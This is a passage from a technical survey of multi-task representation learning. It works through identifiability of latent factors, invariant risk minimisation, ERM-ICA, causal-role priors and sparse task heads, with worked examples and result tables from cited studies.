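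Ge and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Their lower bound covers only algorithms that see just the n labelled examples, so multi-task learning can still do better by using labels for other tasks, which can reduce what the target task has to learn on its own. In the earlier parameter count with 50 tasks, separate regressions had an error of about 0.5σ² and the shared model about 0.07σ². If every input direction had ten times the variance at test time, these errors would become 5σ² and 0.7σ², so the absolute gap would grow tenfold while the ratio stayed at about seven. However, the target task's own head weight remains hard to estimate in a direction that varied little in training, even with a perfect encoder.

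All of this assumes the model has the right form. If the labels are not exactly linear in the features, the best-fitting line depends on where the training inputs are concentrated. Ge and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can then converge to the wrong answer for the new distribution. Weighting each training example by how common it is in the new data relative to the training data can correct this. The method requires knowing these ratios, and their guarantee also requires the ratios to be bounded, which rules out inputs outside the training support.

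The advantage is clearest for new tasks. With n₀ labels, a head on d learned features has an error of order d/n₀, against p/n₀ for regression on all p inputs, but the error of the estimated subspace comes on top. For linear models with k training tasks and n labels each, Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, show that the best achievable squared subspace error is of order

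p/(λnk) + p/(λ²n²k)

where λ is σ_min²/k, the strength of the direction that the tasks cover least. For linear regression with inputs that vary in every direction, this settles how much poorly spread tasks increase the error, a question that the earlier bounds of Tripuraneni and colleagues left open.

In one of their examples, all tasks except one depend on the first factor, and the remaining task depends on the second. Then λ = 1/k, and as long as k is not much larger than n, the squared error is of order p/n. Training on the remaining task alone could achieve the same order of error, so adding more tasks that depend on the first factor does not help to find the second.

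Least-squares estimates of each task's weights are noisiest in directions where the inputs vary little. Cai and colleagues give a case in which the resulting bias in the estimated subspace remains however many tasks are averaged. They correct it by rescaling the estimates so that the noise is equal in all directions.

### Factors that always move together

A direction commonly varies little because factors are correlated. If size and hue each have variance 1 and correlation ρ in training, the direction in which they rise together has variance 1 + ρ, and the direction in which one rises as the other falls has variance 1 − ρ. If the factors are independent in the new data, both variances become 1, and the error of a fitted head grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²).

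| Correlation in training | Variance of the opposing direction | Growth in error when the correlation disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | unlimited |

For any correlation below 1, more labelled examples reduce the error. At exactly 1, even unlimited labels on inputs of this kind are useless for separating the factors. If z₁ = z₂ in every training image, the label of task t is

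y_t = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ = (w₁ + w₂)z₁

Every task's label is then a multiple of the same number. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are linearly independent, so the task matrix has rank 2, but the two tasks have identical labels apart from noise. A thousand more tasks on these images would add no information. Chen and colleagues' spanning condition excludes this case.

An encoder that outputs hue in both coordinates fits the training labels as well as one that outputs size, but it fails to predict size when size and hue are independent in the new data. Its mean squared error is then 2, apart from label noise, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting the average size. Refitting the head can only reduce the error to 1, because the encoder has discarded size.

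If the task matrix does not have full rank, adding a suitable task for the same images can fix it. If two factors such as size and hue are collinear, the training set needs new images that break the linear relationship between them.

### Beyond the training support

Without assumptions about g, extrapolation is impossible, however many tasks there are. Suppose that training covers values of z between −1 and 1, and that x = z there. For z above 1, x could still equal z, or it could equal 2z − 1. Both cases produce the same training data for every task. An input of x = 3 means z = 3 in the first case and z = 2 in the second, so any predictor of z is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

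Extrapolation is possible when the form of the whole predictor is known. For example, if the training data determine a line precisely, they also determine it far away, although the effect of any error in its slope grows with distance. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume linear relations between the observed features and the label, partly to avoid requiring the training and new inputs to overlap. The maximum-likelihood result of Ge and colleagues does not require overlap either, because it also assumes a known form. Their theorem requires the training data to determine every parameter, a condition that neural networks violate.

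Xu and colleagues proved in 2021 that an infinitely wide two-layer network extrapolates linear functions if its training data are diverse enough. That result does not apply to most encoders in the model here, because the label is linear in the factors but usually nonlinear in the input.

Yi and colleagues study a different kind of extrapolation, from observed environments to unseen ones. In their main example, environment a multiplies a base density q(z) by an exponential factor:

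p(z | a) ∝ q(z) exp(f(a) · z)

If the factors z are Gaussian with variance 1, this shifts their mean by f(a). The unknown map g then turns z into x. Two models that agree on all observed environments may disagree on a new one, because f could take any value there. But they must agree if f depends linearly on a known description of each environment and the new environment's description is a weighted sum of the observed ones, with weights that add up to 1.

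Suppose we have data for cells with no drug, with drug A and with drug B. If the drugs' effects on the mean of z add up, the mean under both drugs is the mean under A plus the mean under B minus the mean with no drug. The weights 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1, so the three observed conditions determine the distribution of measurements under both drugs. The theory can also include interactions between drugs. If ten drugs interact only in pairs, the 56 conditions with at most two drugs determine the distributions for all 1,024 combinations.

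These theorems do not contradict the impossibility example, which concerns factor values that never occurred in training. The theorems require every environment to have the same support for z, so they cover changes in how often values occur but not new values. This distinction is less clear in practice when the factors are Gaussian. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so a value ten standard deviations from the mean is inside the support, even though no realistic training set would contain one.

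### Learning which factors to ignore from several environments

Multi-task training with ordinary heads does not protect the old head when a spurious factor's relation to the label changes. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains on several environments, addresses this shift. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation Φ and a single head w that solve

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w is an optimal head on Φ in every environment e

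R_e is the expected loss in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying w to the output of Φ. The constraint should exclude factors whose relation to the label varies, because the best weight for such a factor differs between environments.

In their first example, X₁ is the cause, Y = X₁ + noise, and X₂ = Y + noise. X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X₂ always has variance 1. Regression on both features gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. The constraint therefore selects X₁, whereas ERM on the pooled data relies mostly on X₂.

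Because the constrained problem is hard to optimise, Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes the head at 1 and adds a penalty for each environment in which rescaling the prediction would reduce the loss. Its performance can depend heavily on the optimisation procedure. On a regression problem in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), the test error of IRMv1 was 0.62 with one procedure and 1.00 with another, against 1.37 for ERM.

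Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate how many environments IRM needs in a simple classification model. The label is +1 or −1. Given the label, the stable factors have the same Gaussian distribution in every environment, while the means of the d_e environmental factors vary between environments. If the inputs are a linear function of all factors and the data are unlimited, IRM finds the best predictor based on the stable factors if and only if the number of environments E exceeds d_e.

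The threshold comes from counting equations. Let μ_e and σ_e² be the mean and variance of the environmental factors for label +1 in environment e. A weighted sum of these factors, with weights q, looks stable if q · μ_e = cσ_e² holds in every environment with the same constant c. This gives E equations in d_e + 1 unknowns, the entries of q and c, so there is a nonzero solution if E is at most d_e. For instance, if two environments have variance 1 and means (3, 1) and (1, 3), the sum of the two factors has mean 4 in both. IRM then uses this sum, because it lowers the training loss without violating the constraint. In a third environment with means (−2, −2), the sum has mean −4 and so indicates the wrong label.

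For nonlinear inputs, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental factors on inputs near the training environments and behaves like ERM elsewhere. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as d_e grows, so its IRMv1 loss is nearly optimal. If the correlations reverse in a sufficiently distant environment, it misclassifies almost every example. The theorem shows that the objective barely penalises this predictor, but not that training would find it. To exclude it, the training environments would have to cover the possible environments closely, and ERM would then also do well.

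Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a failure with only two binary features. The first disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The second disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. In a test environment where the second feature disagrees 90% of the time, the squared losses, halved by convention, are:

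| Predictor | Test loss |
|---|---|
| IRM with an unrestricted head | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.28 |
| IRM with a linear head, which IRMv1 approximates | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 |

The linear version does worse than ERM because its constraint is too weak. It requires only that rescaling the prediction would not improve it, and some predictors that use the second feature satisfy this in every environment. Adding training environments does not change the outcome if the second feature disagrees less than 28% of the time in each.

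In the setting that originally motivated IRM, the first feature disagrees with the label 25% of the time and the second 10% or 20%. The linear version works as intended in this setting, with a test loss of 0.375 against 0.985 for ERM, but it is sensitive to sampling error. When Kamath and colleagues used three environments and changed the disagreement rates by at most half a percentage point, the only predictor that satisfied the strict linear constraint was the one that always outputs 0.

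### Counting environments and tasks

The number of environments IRM needs depends strongly on the assumptions. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues require more than p − r + p/r sufficiently different environments, where p is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation. The table compares this condition with the others for 100 inputs and five factors, two stable and three environmental.

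| Goal and setting | Number required | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recover all factors up to a linear map, from tasks | d independent tasks | 5 tasks |
| Find a head that is stable everywhere, linear inputs, general bound | more than p − r + p/r environments | 149 environments |
| Find a head that is stable everywhere, linear inputs, Gaussian factors | more than d_e environments | 4 environments |
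| Recover all factors up to a linear map and a constant, without labels | at least d + 1 environments | 6 environments |

The last row follows from the exponential model of Yi and colleagues, in which the differences f(a) − f(a₀) from a reference environment a₀ serve as task weight vectors. These differences must span all d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 environments. If they span fewer, the data determine only the part of z in their span, just as too few tasks determine only some combinations of the factors.

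Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments are enough in a special case, where the inputs take finitely many values, the head is unrestricted and the probabilities are an analytic function of the environment. In a talk on their results, Rosenfeld and colleagues said that having more environments than environmental factors seems unachievable in practice. They suggested that, under suitable assumptions, on the order of √d_e or even log d_e environments might be enough, where d_e is the number of environmental factors.

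Training on five tasks recovers all five factors, including the three environmental ones, but does not identify which of them a head should ignore. Four environments are enough to identify these for one label, but the guarantee requires inputs that are linear in the factors. Rosenfeld and colleagues found no useful environment count for the nonlinear problem. In principle, training on enough tasks can turn that problem into the linear one, because h(x) = Az is linear in the factors even when x is not. After that, d_e + 1 environments are enough.

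## Separating the factors by independence or by changing causal roles

Training on d independent tasks recovers the factors z only as a linear mixture, h(x) = Az. To remove a single spurious factor, one must undo A, up to the order and scale of the factors. This requires a further assumption, such as that the factors vary independently of one another, or that a factor causes the label in some tasks and results from it in others.

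### Adding independence to the objective

Ahuja and colleagues add a constraint to ERM and call the result independence-constrained ERM (IC-ERM):

minimise R(Θ ∘ Φ), where the coordinates of Φ(x) are mutually independent

Φ is the encoder, Θ is the matrix whose rows are the task heads, and R is the expected loss over all tasks. Mutual independence is stricter than zero correlation because it requires that knowing some coordinates gives no information about the others.

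Their Theorem 1 covers k = d tasks with an invertible weight matrix. If the true factors are mutually independent, have finite variance and are not Gaussian, every solution of IC-ERM equals the true factors up to permutation and scaling. The label noise can have any zero-mean distribution, as long as it is independent of the factors. Applying independent component analysis (ICA), the standard method for separating linear mixtures, directly to the d noisy labels would need a version of ICA that tolerates noise, and those versions require the noise to be Gaussian.

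The first half of the proof repeats the counting argument for linear identifiability, which shows that only representations of the form Az, with A invertible, reach the lowest loss. The second half uses Darmois's 1953 theorem that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, any variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. No factor is Gaussian, so none can appear in two coordinates of Az. Since A is invertible, each coordinate must then contain exactly one factor.

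For example, suppose two independent factors are each −1 or +1 with equal probability. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are uncorrelated. But if the first coordinate is √2, both factors must be 1, so the second coordinate must be 0. The coordinates are therefore dependent, and the constraint excludes this rotation.

With two independent Gaussian factors of equal variance, the rotated coordinates are also independent and Gaussian, so the independence constraint does not rule out any rotation, however much data there is. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) point out in *DSReg* that no criterion that depends only on the distribution of the representation can separate two such factors. A single Gaussian factor among non-Gaussian ones does not cause this problem, because there is no other Gaussian factor for it to mix with.

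### Train, whiten, rotate

Enforcing independence while training a neural network is difficult, so Ahuja and colleagues approximate IC-ERM with a procedure they call ERM-ICA:

1. Train the encoder and heads with ordinary ERM.
2. Whiten the representation, which means transforming it linearly so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
3. Find the linear transformation of the whitened representation that makes its coordinates as independent as possible, as measured by their mutual information.

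Whitening linearly transforms the data into uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. Independent factors are also uncorrelated, and one can choose their units so that each has variance 1. The only linear maps between the whitened data and the factors are then rotations and reflections. For six factors, this reduces the 36 unknown entries of A to 15 unknown angles, apart from reflections.

The third step uses the fact that a mixture of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. In the example with factors of −1 or +1, take the coordinate z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ. The average of its fourth power is

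1 + sin²(2θ)

Suppose two independent factors each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability, and we rotate the axes to look for them. The average fourth power of a coordinate is 1 when the coordinate equals a single factor and 2 at 45 degrees, so minimising it finds the true factors. For standard Gaussian factors the average is 3 at every angle, so nearly Gaussian factors are hard to separate in practice. With 5,000 examples, the sampling error of this average is about 0.07 for standardised Gaussian data, so a factor whose true value is 2.95 would be difficult to tell from a Gaussian one.

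Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM-ICA has the same guarantee as IC-ERM when k = d. In the proof, they state that one non-Gaussian factor is enough. This condition is too weak, because with two Gaussian factors and one non-Gaussian factor, the two Gaussian ones stay mixed. The theorem is unaffected because it assumes that no factor is Gaussian.

Real encoders satisfy h(x) = Az only approximately. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove that whitening and ICA still work in this case. If the representations from two training runs agree up to a linear map with error ε, then after whitening and a well-converged ICA they agree up to order and sign, with error at most Kε + K′ε². The constants depend on the representation's variance in each direction, and are likely to be large if some direction has very little variance,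 because whitening magnifies the errors in that direction.

### Recovery from a single task

Recovering all the factors from one task requires much stronger assumptions. Ahuja and colleagues first absorb the task weights into the factors by defining u_i = γ_i z_i, where γ_i is the weight of factor i. The label is then the plain sum u₁ + … + u_d plus noise. Their Theorem 2 recovers u up to permutation under these conditions:

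- The label depends on every factor, and all the u_i are independent and have the same distribution.
- The learner restricts itself to representations whose coordinates are also independent and identically distributed.
- The logarithm of the density of u_i is a polynomial of odd degree p, where p is at least 4(d − 1) and possibly much larger.
- The candidate encoders are smooth invertible functions that distort volumes only in a limited, polynomial way.

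The first condition means that every factor contributes equally to the variance of the label. It also excludes factors of different kinds. In 3D Shapes, hue takes 10 values and shape takes 4, so no choice of weights can give them the same distribution.

The third condition is just as restrictive. A Gaussian has a log-density of degree 2, but six factors would need a degree of at least 21, and 50 factors at least 197. Because the degree is odd, the density would grow without limit in one direction, so the range of u_i must also end somewhere on that side.

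The degree grows with d because determining more factors requires sums of higher powers. The proof shows that the learned and true factors must have the same sum, the same sum of squares, and so on up to the sum of p-th powers. If two numbers have a sum of 5 and a sum of squares of 13, they must be 2 and 3, in some order. Three numbers also require the sum of cubes, and d numbers require d such sums.

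With more than one task but fewer than d, only one of the tasks needs to meet the conditions. The theorem shows that recovery from a single label is possible in principle, but hardly any real dataset will satisfy its conditions. It applies to IC-ERM but not to ERM-ICA, for which Ahuja and colleagues have no guarantee with fewer than d tasks.

### Experiments with half as many tasks as factors

Ahuja and colleagues tested ERM-ICA on simulated data with 16, 24 and 50 factors, each of them 0 or 1 with equal probability. A random two-layer invertible network turned the factors into inputs. The number of tasks was half, three quarters or all of the number of factors, and the task weights and label noise were drawn from a standard Gaussian. They used 5,000 examples for training and testing, and another 1,250 for choosing settings. They compared ERM-ICA with the unchanged ERM representation and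 with the same representation rotated to its principal components, the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance.

In regression, ERM-ICA had a clearly higher MCC than both alternatives for all three numbers of factors, even with half as many tasks as factors. All methods predicted the labels about equally well, as one would expect, because their representations differ only by an invertible linear map and the linear heads were refitted.

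Neither theorem implies the success with d/2 tasks. The factors are discrete, and random weights give the rescaled factors different distributions, so Theorem 2 does not apply. The labels constrain only half of the directions in the representation, and the content of the other half depends on the network. The shallow generating network probably helped, because it may have kept the unconstrained directions close to linear in the factors. Factors with two equally likely values probably helped too. They are the easiest case for ICA, because no standardised variable has a lower average fourth power.

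The gains were smaller with yes-or-no labels. At 24 factors and 12 tasks, ERM-ICA was no longer the best method, and at 50 factors it did not help. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to the first step, where ERM did not reach the best possible classifier. Recovering the factors requires the exact probability of each label. They had increased the spread of the task weights to make the labels predictable, which pushes most probabilities close to 0 or 1. A model can learn from such labels which side of a boundary an input is on, but little about how far it is from the boundary.

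In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and Juhos (2024) prove that an ordinary classifier recovers the factors up to a linear map if the data follow a particular model. They also found that training on simple classification tasks achieved this on a standard disentanglement benchmark.

### The same rotation on large encoders

Nelson and colleagues applied whitening and ICA to pairs of existing networks and measured how well ICA aligned their representations without using matched examples. They compared this with the best rotation fitted to matched examples. ICA achieved 25% of that rotation's improvement for two small language models, 40% for two image classifiers and almost 60% for one pair of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of their inputs.

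In a second experiment, Nelson and colleagues tested prediction under distribution shift. They used features from OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells, to predict whether a given gene had been altered in the cells. They tested the predictor on plates of cells that were not in its training data, because technical differences between plates can mislead it. The table shows the AUROC averaged over six genes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

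| Features | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 |
| Whitened | 0.72 |
| Whitened, then rotated at random | 0.70 |
| Whitened, then rotated by ICA | 0.73 |

An unregularised linear head would score the same on all three whitened versions. Nelson and colleagues instead used decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, so the choice of coordinates matters. ICA improved on whitening alone for all six genes, by a modest 0.004 to 0.025. The encoder was trained on images rather than on several labelled tasks.

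### Correlated and Gaussian factors

If the true factors are correlated, ERM-ICA cannot return them, because whitening forces its coordinates to be uncorrelated. For two factors with correlation ρ, no pair of uncorrelated coordinates can have an MCC above

(√(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ))/2

This limit is 0.97 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.85 for a correlation of 0.9. ICA may do worse than the limit. If size and hue both have variance 1, and hue equals 0.9 × size plus independent noise, ICA returns size and the noise because those are the independent quantities, and the MCC is 0.72. Lachapelle and colleagues found that ERM-ICA failed on correlated factors in their 3D Shapes test.

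ERM-ICA does not worsen the predictions of an unregularised linear head. IC-ERM can worsen them when no linear mixture of the factors has independent coordinates, because its independence constraint then conflicts with reaching the lowest loss. Both methods need the factors to be independent only in the training data. Once they have separated the coordinates, correlation between size and hue in a new environment does no harm, provided that the encoder still computes the same function of the factors.

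Correlation also makes the MCC misleading. The entangled coordinates 2 × size + hue and size + 2 × hue have an MCC of 0.89 if size and hue are uncorrelated, but 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the mixing is the same. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found that entangled encoders can score up to 0.97 when the factors are correlated. They also show that random coordinates unrelated to the factors can score well above zero when there are many coordinates and few examples. With m coordinates and n examples, the score is of order √(2 log m / n), or about 0.3 for 100 of each. For 16 coordinates and 5,000 examples it is about 0.03, so this problem does not explain the results of Ahuja and colleagues.

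Recent work relaxes both assumptions by using information other than the shape of the distribution. Zheng and colleagues separate Gaussian factors by which parts of the input each one affects. If wall hue changes some pixels and floor hue changes others, a rotated coordinate that mixes the two hues changes both sets. Their method therefore searches for the rotation in which the inputs depend on as few coordinates as possible. It requires that the effects of different factors do not cancel systematically, and that no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables, though the sets may overlap or one may contain the other. The hue and brightness of the same object would probably violate the second condition.

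*Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) does not assume that the factors are independent or that their distribution has a particular form. It studies linear mixtures observed in several domains, where each domain scales the factors differently, and proves that these differences can be used to identify dependent factors up to permutation and scaling.

### Factors that switch between cause and effect

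In Chen and colleagues' model, a factor can cause the label in one task and be an effect of it in another. This variation across tasks makes it possible to separate the factors, even when they are Gaussian.

Training has two stages. The first is ordinary multi-task regression, which gives h = Az. This works even with a spurious factor because, in a linear Gaussian model, the best prediction is a weighted sum of the factors, whether they are causes or effects. The counting argument applies to these weights, so the first stage needs d tasks whose best predictors are linearly independent.

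The second stage freezes the encoder and fits what Chen and colleagues call a multi-task linear causal model (MTLCM). It describes the factors given the label y and the task t as independent Gaussians:

- if factor i is a cause in task t, z_i has mean 0 and variance 1;
- if factor i is an effect in task t, z_i has mean γ_ti y and variance σ_s².

This is the conditional prior. Let a_t be the vector with entry γ_ti for each effect and 0 for each cause, and let Λ_t be the diagonal matrix of the variances. Averaging over the unknown factors gives the marginal likelihood of the representation:

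h | y, t ~ N(y A a_t, A Λ_t Aᵀ + σ_o² I)

where σ_o² is the variance of a small amount of added noise. Because this has a closed form, one can choose A, the role of each factor in each task and the coefficients γ_ti by maximising it directly. The separated factors for a new input are A⁻¹h(x), so nobody needs to know the label at test time.

Two factors show why changing roles help. Let σ_s be 0.1, and ignore σ_o. In task 1, size is a cause and hue an effect, so Λ₁ has the diagonal entries 1 and 0.01. In task 2 the roles are reversed, so Λ₂ has the entries 0.01 and 1. Write Σ₁ and Σ₂ for the covariance matrices of h given the label in the two tasks. Then

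Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹ = A Λ₁Λ₂⁻¹ A⁻¹

The columns of A are the eigenvectors of this matrix, with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01. Since the eigenvalues differ, the data determine each column up to scale. With task 1 alone, many matrices A would give the same covariance. ICA cannot separate Gaussian factors because a rotation does not change their joint distribution, whereas here no rotation leaves both covariance matrices unchanged.

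### The 2d + 1 conditions

Theorem 3.8, the general result, gives conditions under which MTLCM recovers the factors up to permutation and scaling. Two numbers per factor describe the conditional prior, one related to its mean and one to its variance, so there are 2d numbers for d factors. The theorem requires 2d + 1 combinations of label and task, u = (y, t), such that the 2d vectors obtained by subtracting the first combination's numbers from each of the others' are linearly independent. Training must also reach the best possible likelihood, and the solution must be unique.

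Different values of y within one task can supply some of the 2d + 1 combinations, but the variances depend only on the task, so the combinations must come from at least d + 1 tasks with different patterns of roles. Six factors require 13 combinations from at least seven tasks, one more than the encoder already needs. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example above, two tasks separated two factors, while the theorem would require three tasks.

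Factors remain inseparable if they have the same causal role as each other in every task. If size and hue are either both causes or both effects in each task, one can rotate the pair and adjust the coefficients γ_ti without changing the likelihood.

Knowing the factors' causal roles could also help when a spurious factor's relation to the label changes, a shift under which ordinary multi-task heads fail. If the model correctly identifies which factors are effects of the label, a head can ignore their coordinates. Chen and colleagues measured how well their method recovers the factors, but not its accuracy after such a shift.

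### A prior that ignores part of the label's information

The conditional prior simplifies the causal model behind it. If y = z₁ + z₂ and y = 0, then z₂ = −z₁, so causes that were independent become dependent once the label is known. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and obtain independent factors by averaging equally over all possible task weights, after which the label carries no information about its causes. But each real task has fixed weights, so the theorem does not strictly cover data from the process that motivates it.

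The size of the mismatch depends on the label noise. Take two causes with weights of 0.5 each.

| Standard deviation of label noise | Change in each cause's mean per unit of y | Correlation of the causes given y |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.07 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the prior is nearly correct. In the second row, the mean of each cause changes with the label, and the model uses this kind of change to identify an effect. Chen and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation between 2 and 3 in their simulations, so the results do not show how well the method works with precise labels.

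The model also leaves out hidden variables that influence both a factor and the label, and any causal relations among the factors. Chen and colleagues defend the simpler structure with examples from drug discovery. Chemists often choose molecules to test based on their resemblance to a promising one, so structural features can correlate with potency without contributing to it.

### Results on simulated factors

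Chen and colleagues compared MTLCM with two methods that also use the label to separate factors. iVAE is a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to encode and reconstruct data) whose prior on the factors depends on the label. iCaRL allows the factors to be dependent given the label, but is harder to train. They also included a version of each method that received the task index.

The linear tests used 200 tasks with 100 examples each and between 3 and 50 factors, mixed by a random matrix. The nonlinear tests used 500 tasks with 200 examples each and 20 factors, which a random neural network turned into 50, 100 or 200 observed variables. The table shows, in per cent, the range of average strong MCC scores, which are computed without a linear alignment to the true factors.

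| Method | Linear mixing | Nonlinear mixing |
|---|---|---|
| MTLCM | 99–100 | 84–98 |
| iVAE | 74–88 | 59–77 |
| iVAE with task index | 76–100 | 56–80 |
| iCaRL | 66–80 | 53–63 |
| iCaRL with task index | 62–81 | 57–70 |

The data closely followed MTLCM's assumptions, which favours it over the more general methods. In the linear tests, knowing the task index was sometimes enough for iVAE to match MTLCM. For example, both scored almost 100 when two of the 10 factors were causes. MTLCM's advantage was more consistent in the nonlinear tests, where it starts from the multi-task encoder.

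The encoder also limits MTLCM's score. The lowest score, 84, came with 12 causes and 200 observed variables, where the encoder's weak MCC, computed after linear alignment, was also 84. The second stage therefore separated nearly everything that the first had recovered, and it identified every factor's role correctly in all tasks.

Separation is harder on more realistic scenes. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested methods with conditional priors on computer-generated images and videos, without using several labelled tasks. They kept the prior fixed and varied what the network had to predict. The representations contained most of the information about the factors but did not separate them. On images with seven factors, reconstruction gave an R² (the share of the factors' variance that the representation explains) of 0.91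 but an MCC of only 0.48. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two versions of the same image, raised the MCC to 0.62. On videos of robots with 57 factors, the best method had an R² of 0.92 and an MCC of 0.36.

### Superconductors and small molecules

On real data, Chen and colleagues predicted 80 properties, such as mean atomic mass, of 21,263 superconductors from their chemical formulas. The percentages below measure agreement between pairs of training runs.

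| Latent dimensions | MTLCM, strong MCC | Encoder, weak MCC | iVAE, strong MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 96.9 | 97.2 | 33.2 |
| 20 | 84.6 | 93.2 | 30.7 |
| 40 | 46.3 | 78.6 | 37.4 |
| 80 | 48.9 | 52.0 | 45.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the fall in strong MCC that the 80 properties amount to at most 10 to 20 independent tasks. The tasks would not determine any directions beyond that number, so each run would fill them differently.

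The effective number of tasks limits linear recovery, so the weak scores are better evidence about it than the strong scores. The weak scores fall more slowly and are still at 93.2 at 20 dimensions, so most of the fall in the strong score comes from the second stage. The factors' roles may vary too little between tasks for that stage to separate 20 factors.

The weak scores also give only a rough estimate of how many directions the runs share. If the runs agreed perfectly on some directions and not at all on the rest, the score at 40 dimensions would correspond to about 31 shared directions and the score at 80 to about 42. Both figures are probably too high, since unconstrained directions can also resemble each other between runs.

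On the small molecules of QM9, MTLCM's strong MCC stayed above 90 for up to eight dimensions and was close to the encoder's weak score. The encoder was a graph neural network that uses the three-dimensional positions of the atoms. The two-stage method therefore works with a much more complex encoder than the one in the simulations.

Nelson and colleagues use "statistical identifiability" to mean agreement between runs and "structural identifiability" to mean recovery of the true factors. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, but not the reverse. For example, principal component analysis gives the same coordinates, apart from their signs, in every run on the same data, even if those coordinates don't correspond to separate causes.

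One reason for caution with the molecular data is that every molecule has all the labels, so its factors have the same distribution in every task. In MTLCM, that distribution changes with the factors' causal roles. If a computed property exactly equals one factor, that factor does not vary once the label is given, and its mean moves one for one with the label. MTLCM would then classify the factor as an effect, although it is the label's only cause. Every training run could make the same mistake and still produce an MCC close to 100.

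## Separating the factors by sparse task predictors

In many tasks, the label depends on only a few of the factors behind the input. Lachapelle and colleagues call such a task sparse and call the factors it uses the task's support. Supports can differ between tasks, and the learner does not know them. If they differ enough, one can undo the mixing matrix A in h(x) = Az by requiring every head to use as few coordinates as possible. This doesn't require the factors to be independent, as ICA does, or to switch between cause and effect.

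### How mixing makes a sparse head dense

Suppose the encoder outputs size + hue and size − hue. To predict a label with weight a on size and weight b on hue, the head must use the weights (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2.

| Label | Head on separated factors | Head on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × size | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| 2 × hue | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |
| 3 × size + 2 × hue | (3, 2) | (2.5, 0.5) |
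| size + hue | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The labels 3 × size and 2 × hue each need one non-zero weight on the separated factors and two on the mixture, so heads limited to one non-zero weight cannot fit them from the mixture. The labels size + hue and size − hue are exceptions, because they need fewer weights on the mixture. For labels that use both factors, this happens only when the factors' weights are equal or exact opposites, which has probability zero if the weights come from a continuous distribution.

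Lachapelle and colleagues show in Proposition 2.4 that, for any invertible A, the best head on h(x) = Az with unlimited data is WA⁻¹, where W holds the true task weights. If A only reorders and rescales the factors, WA⁻¹ has as many non-zero columns as W. Otherwise, multiplying by A⁻¹ usually makes some of W's zero entries non-zero.

Limiting the number of non-zero weights reduces overfitting on either kind of representation because it leaves fewer heads to choose from. The limit still allows the correct head when the factors are separated, but usually excludes it when they are mixed, in which case some error remains however much data there is.

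### Fewer labels for a new task

An unregularised head predicts equally well from separated and mixed factors, so separation can improve accuracy only through how the head is trained. Lachapelle and colleagues measured this effect with 100 simulated factors, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring factors. The mixed representation was a random rotation of these factors. They fitted heads with the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the weights and sets many weights to zero, and with ridge regression, which penalises their squares.

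When the label used only five factors, the lasso on separated factors explained more than half of the label's variance with 25 training examples, while the other combinations of method and representation explained almost none. The lasso reached its best accuracy with 50 examples on separated factors and 150 on mixed factors. Ridge regression gave the same results on both representations, because a rotation does not change the sum of squared weights. The advantage of the lasso on separated factors shrank when the label used 80 of the 100 factors, and with enough examples all methods performed similarly.

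The test examples came from the training distribution, so this experiment measures how many labels a head needs but doesn't test its performance under a shift. Sparsity can increase the error under a shift because it does not distinguish causes of the label from effects. Suppose the label Y is the sum of five independent causes plus noise, and S is an effect equal to Y plus further noise. All causes and noise terms have variance 1. A head that uses all five causes has a mean squared error of 1. A head that uses only S has an error of 0.86 with one weight instead of five, so a strong sparsity penalty favours it. If S changes to −Y plus noise in a new environment, the error of that head rises to about 21. S is easy to remove when it has its own coordinate, but this requires knowing which coordinate to remove.

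### Training the encoder for sparse heads

To obtain separated factors in the first place, Lachapelle and colleagues train the encoder so that sparse heads work well on it. For tasks with one numerical label, the problem is

minimise over h: the average over tasks of the loss of v_t · h(x)

where v_t is the best head for task t with at most as many non-zero weights as w_t

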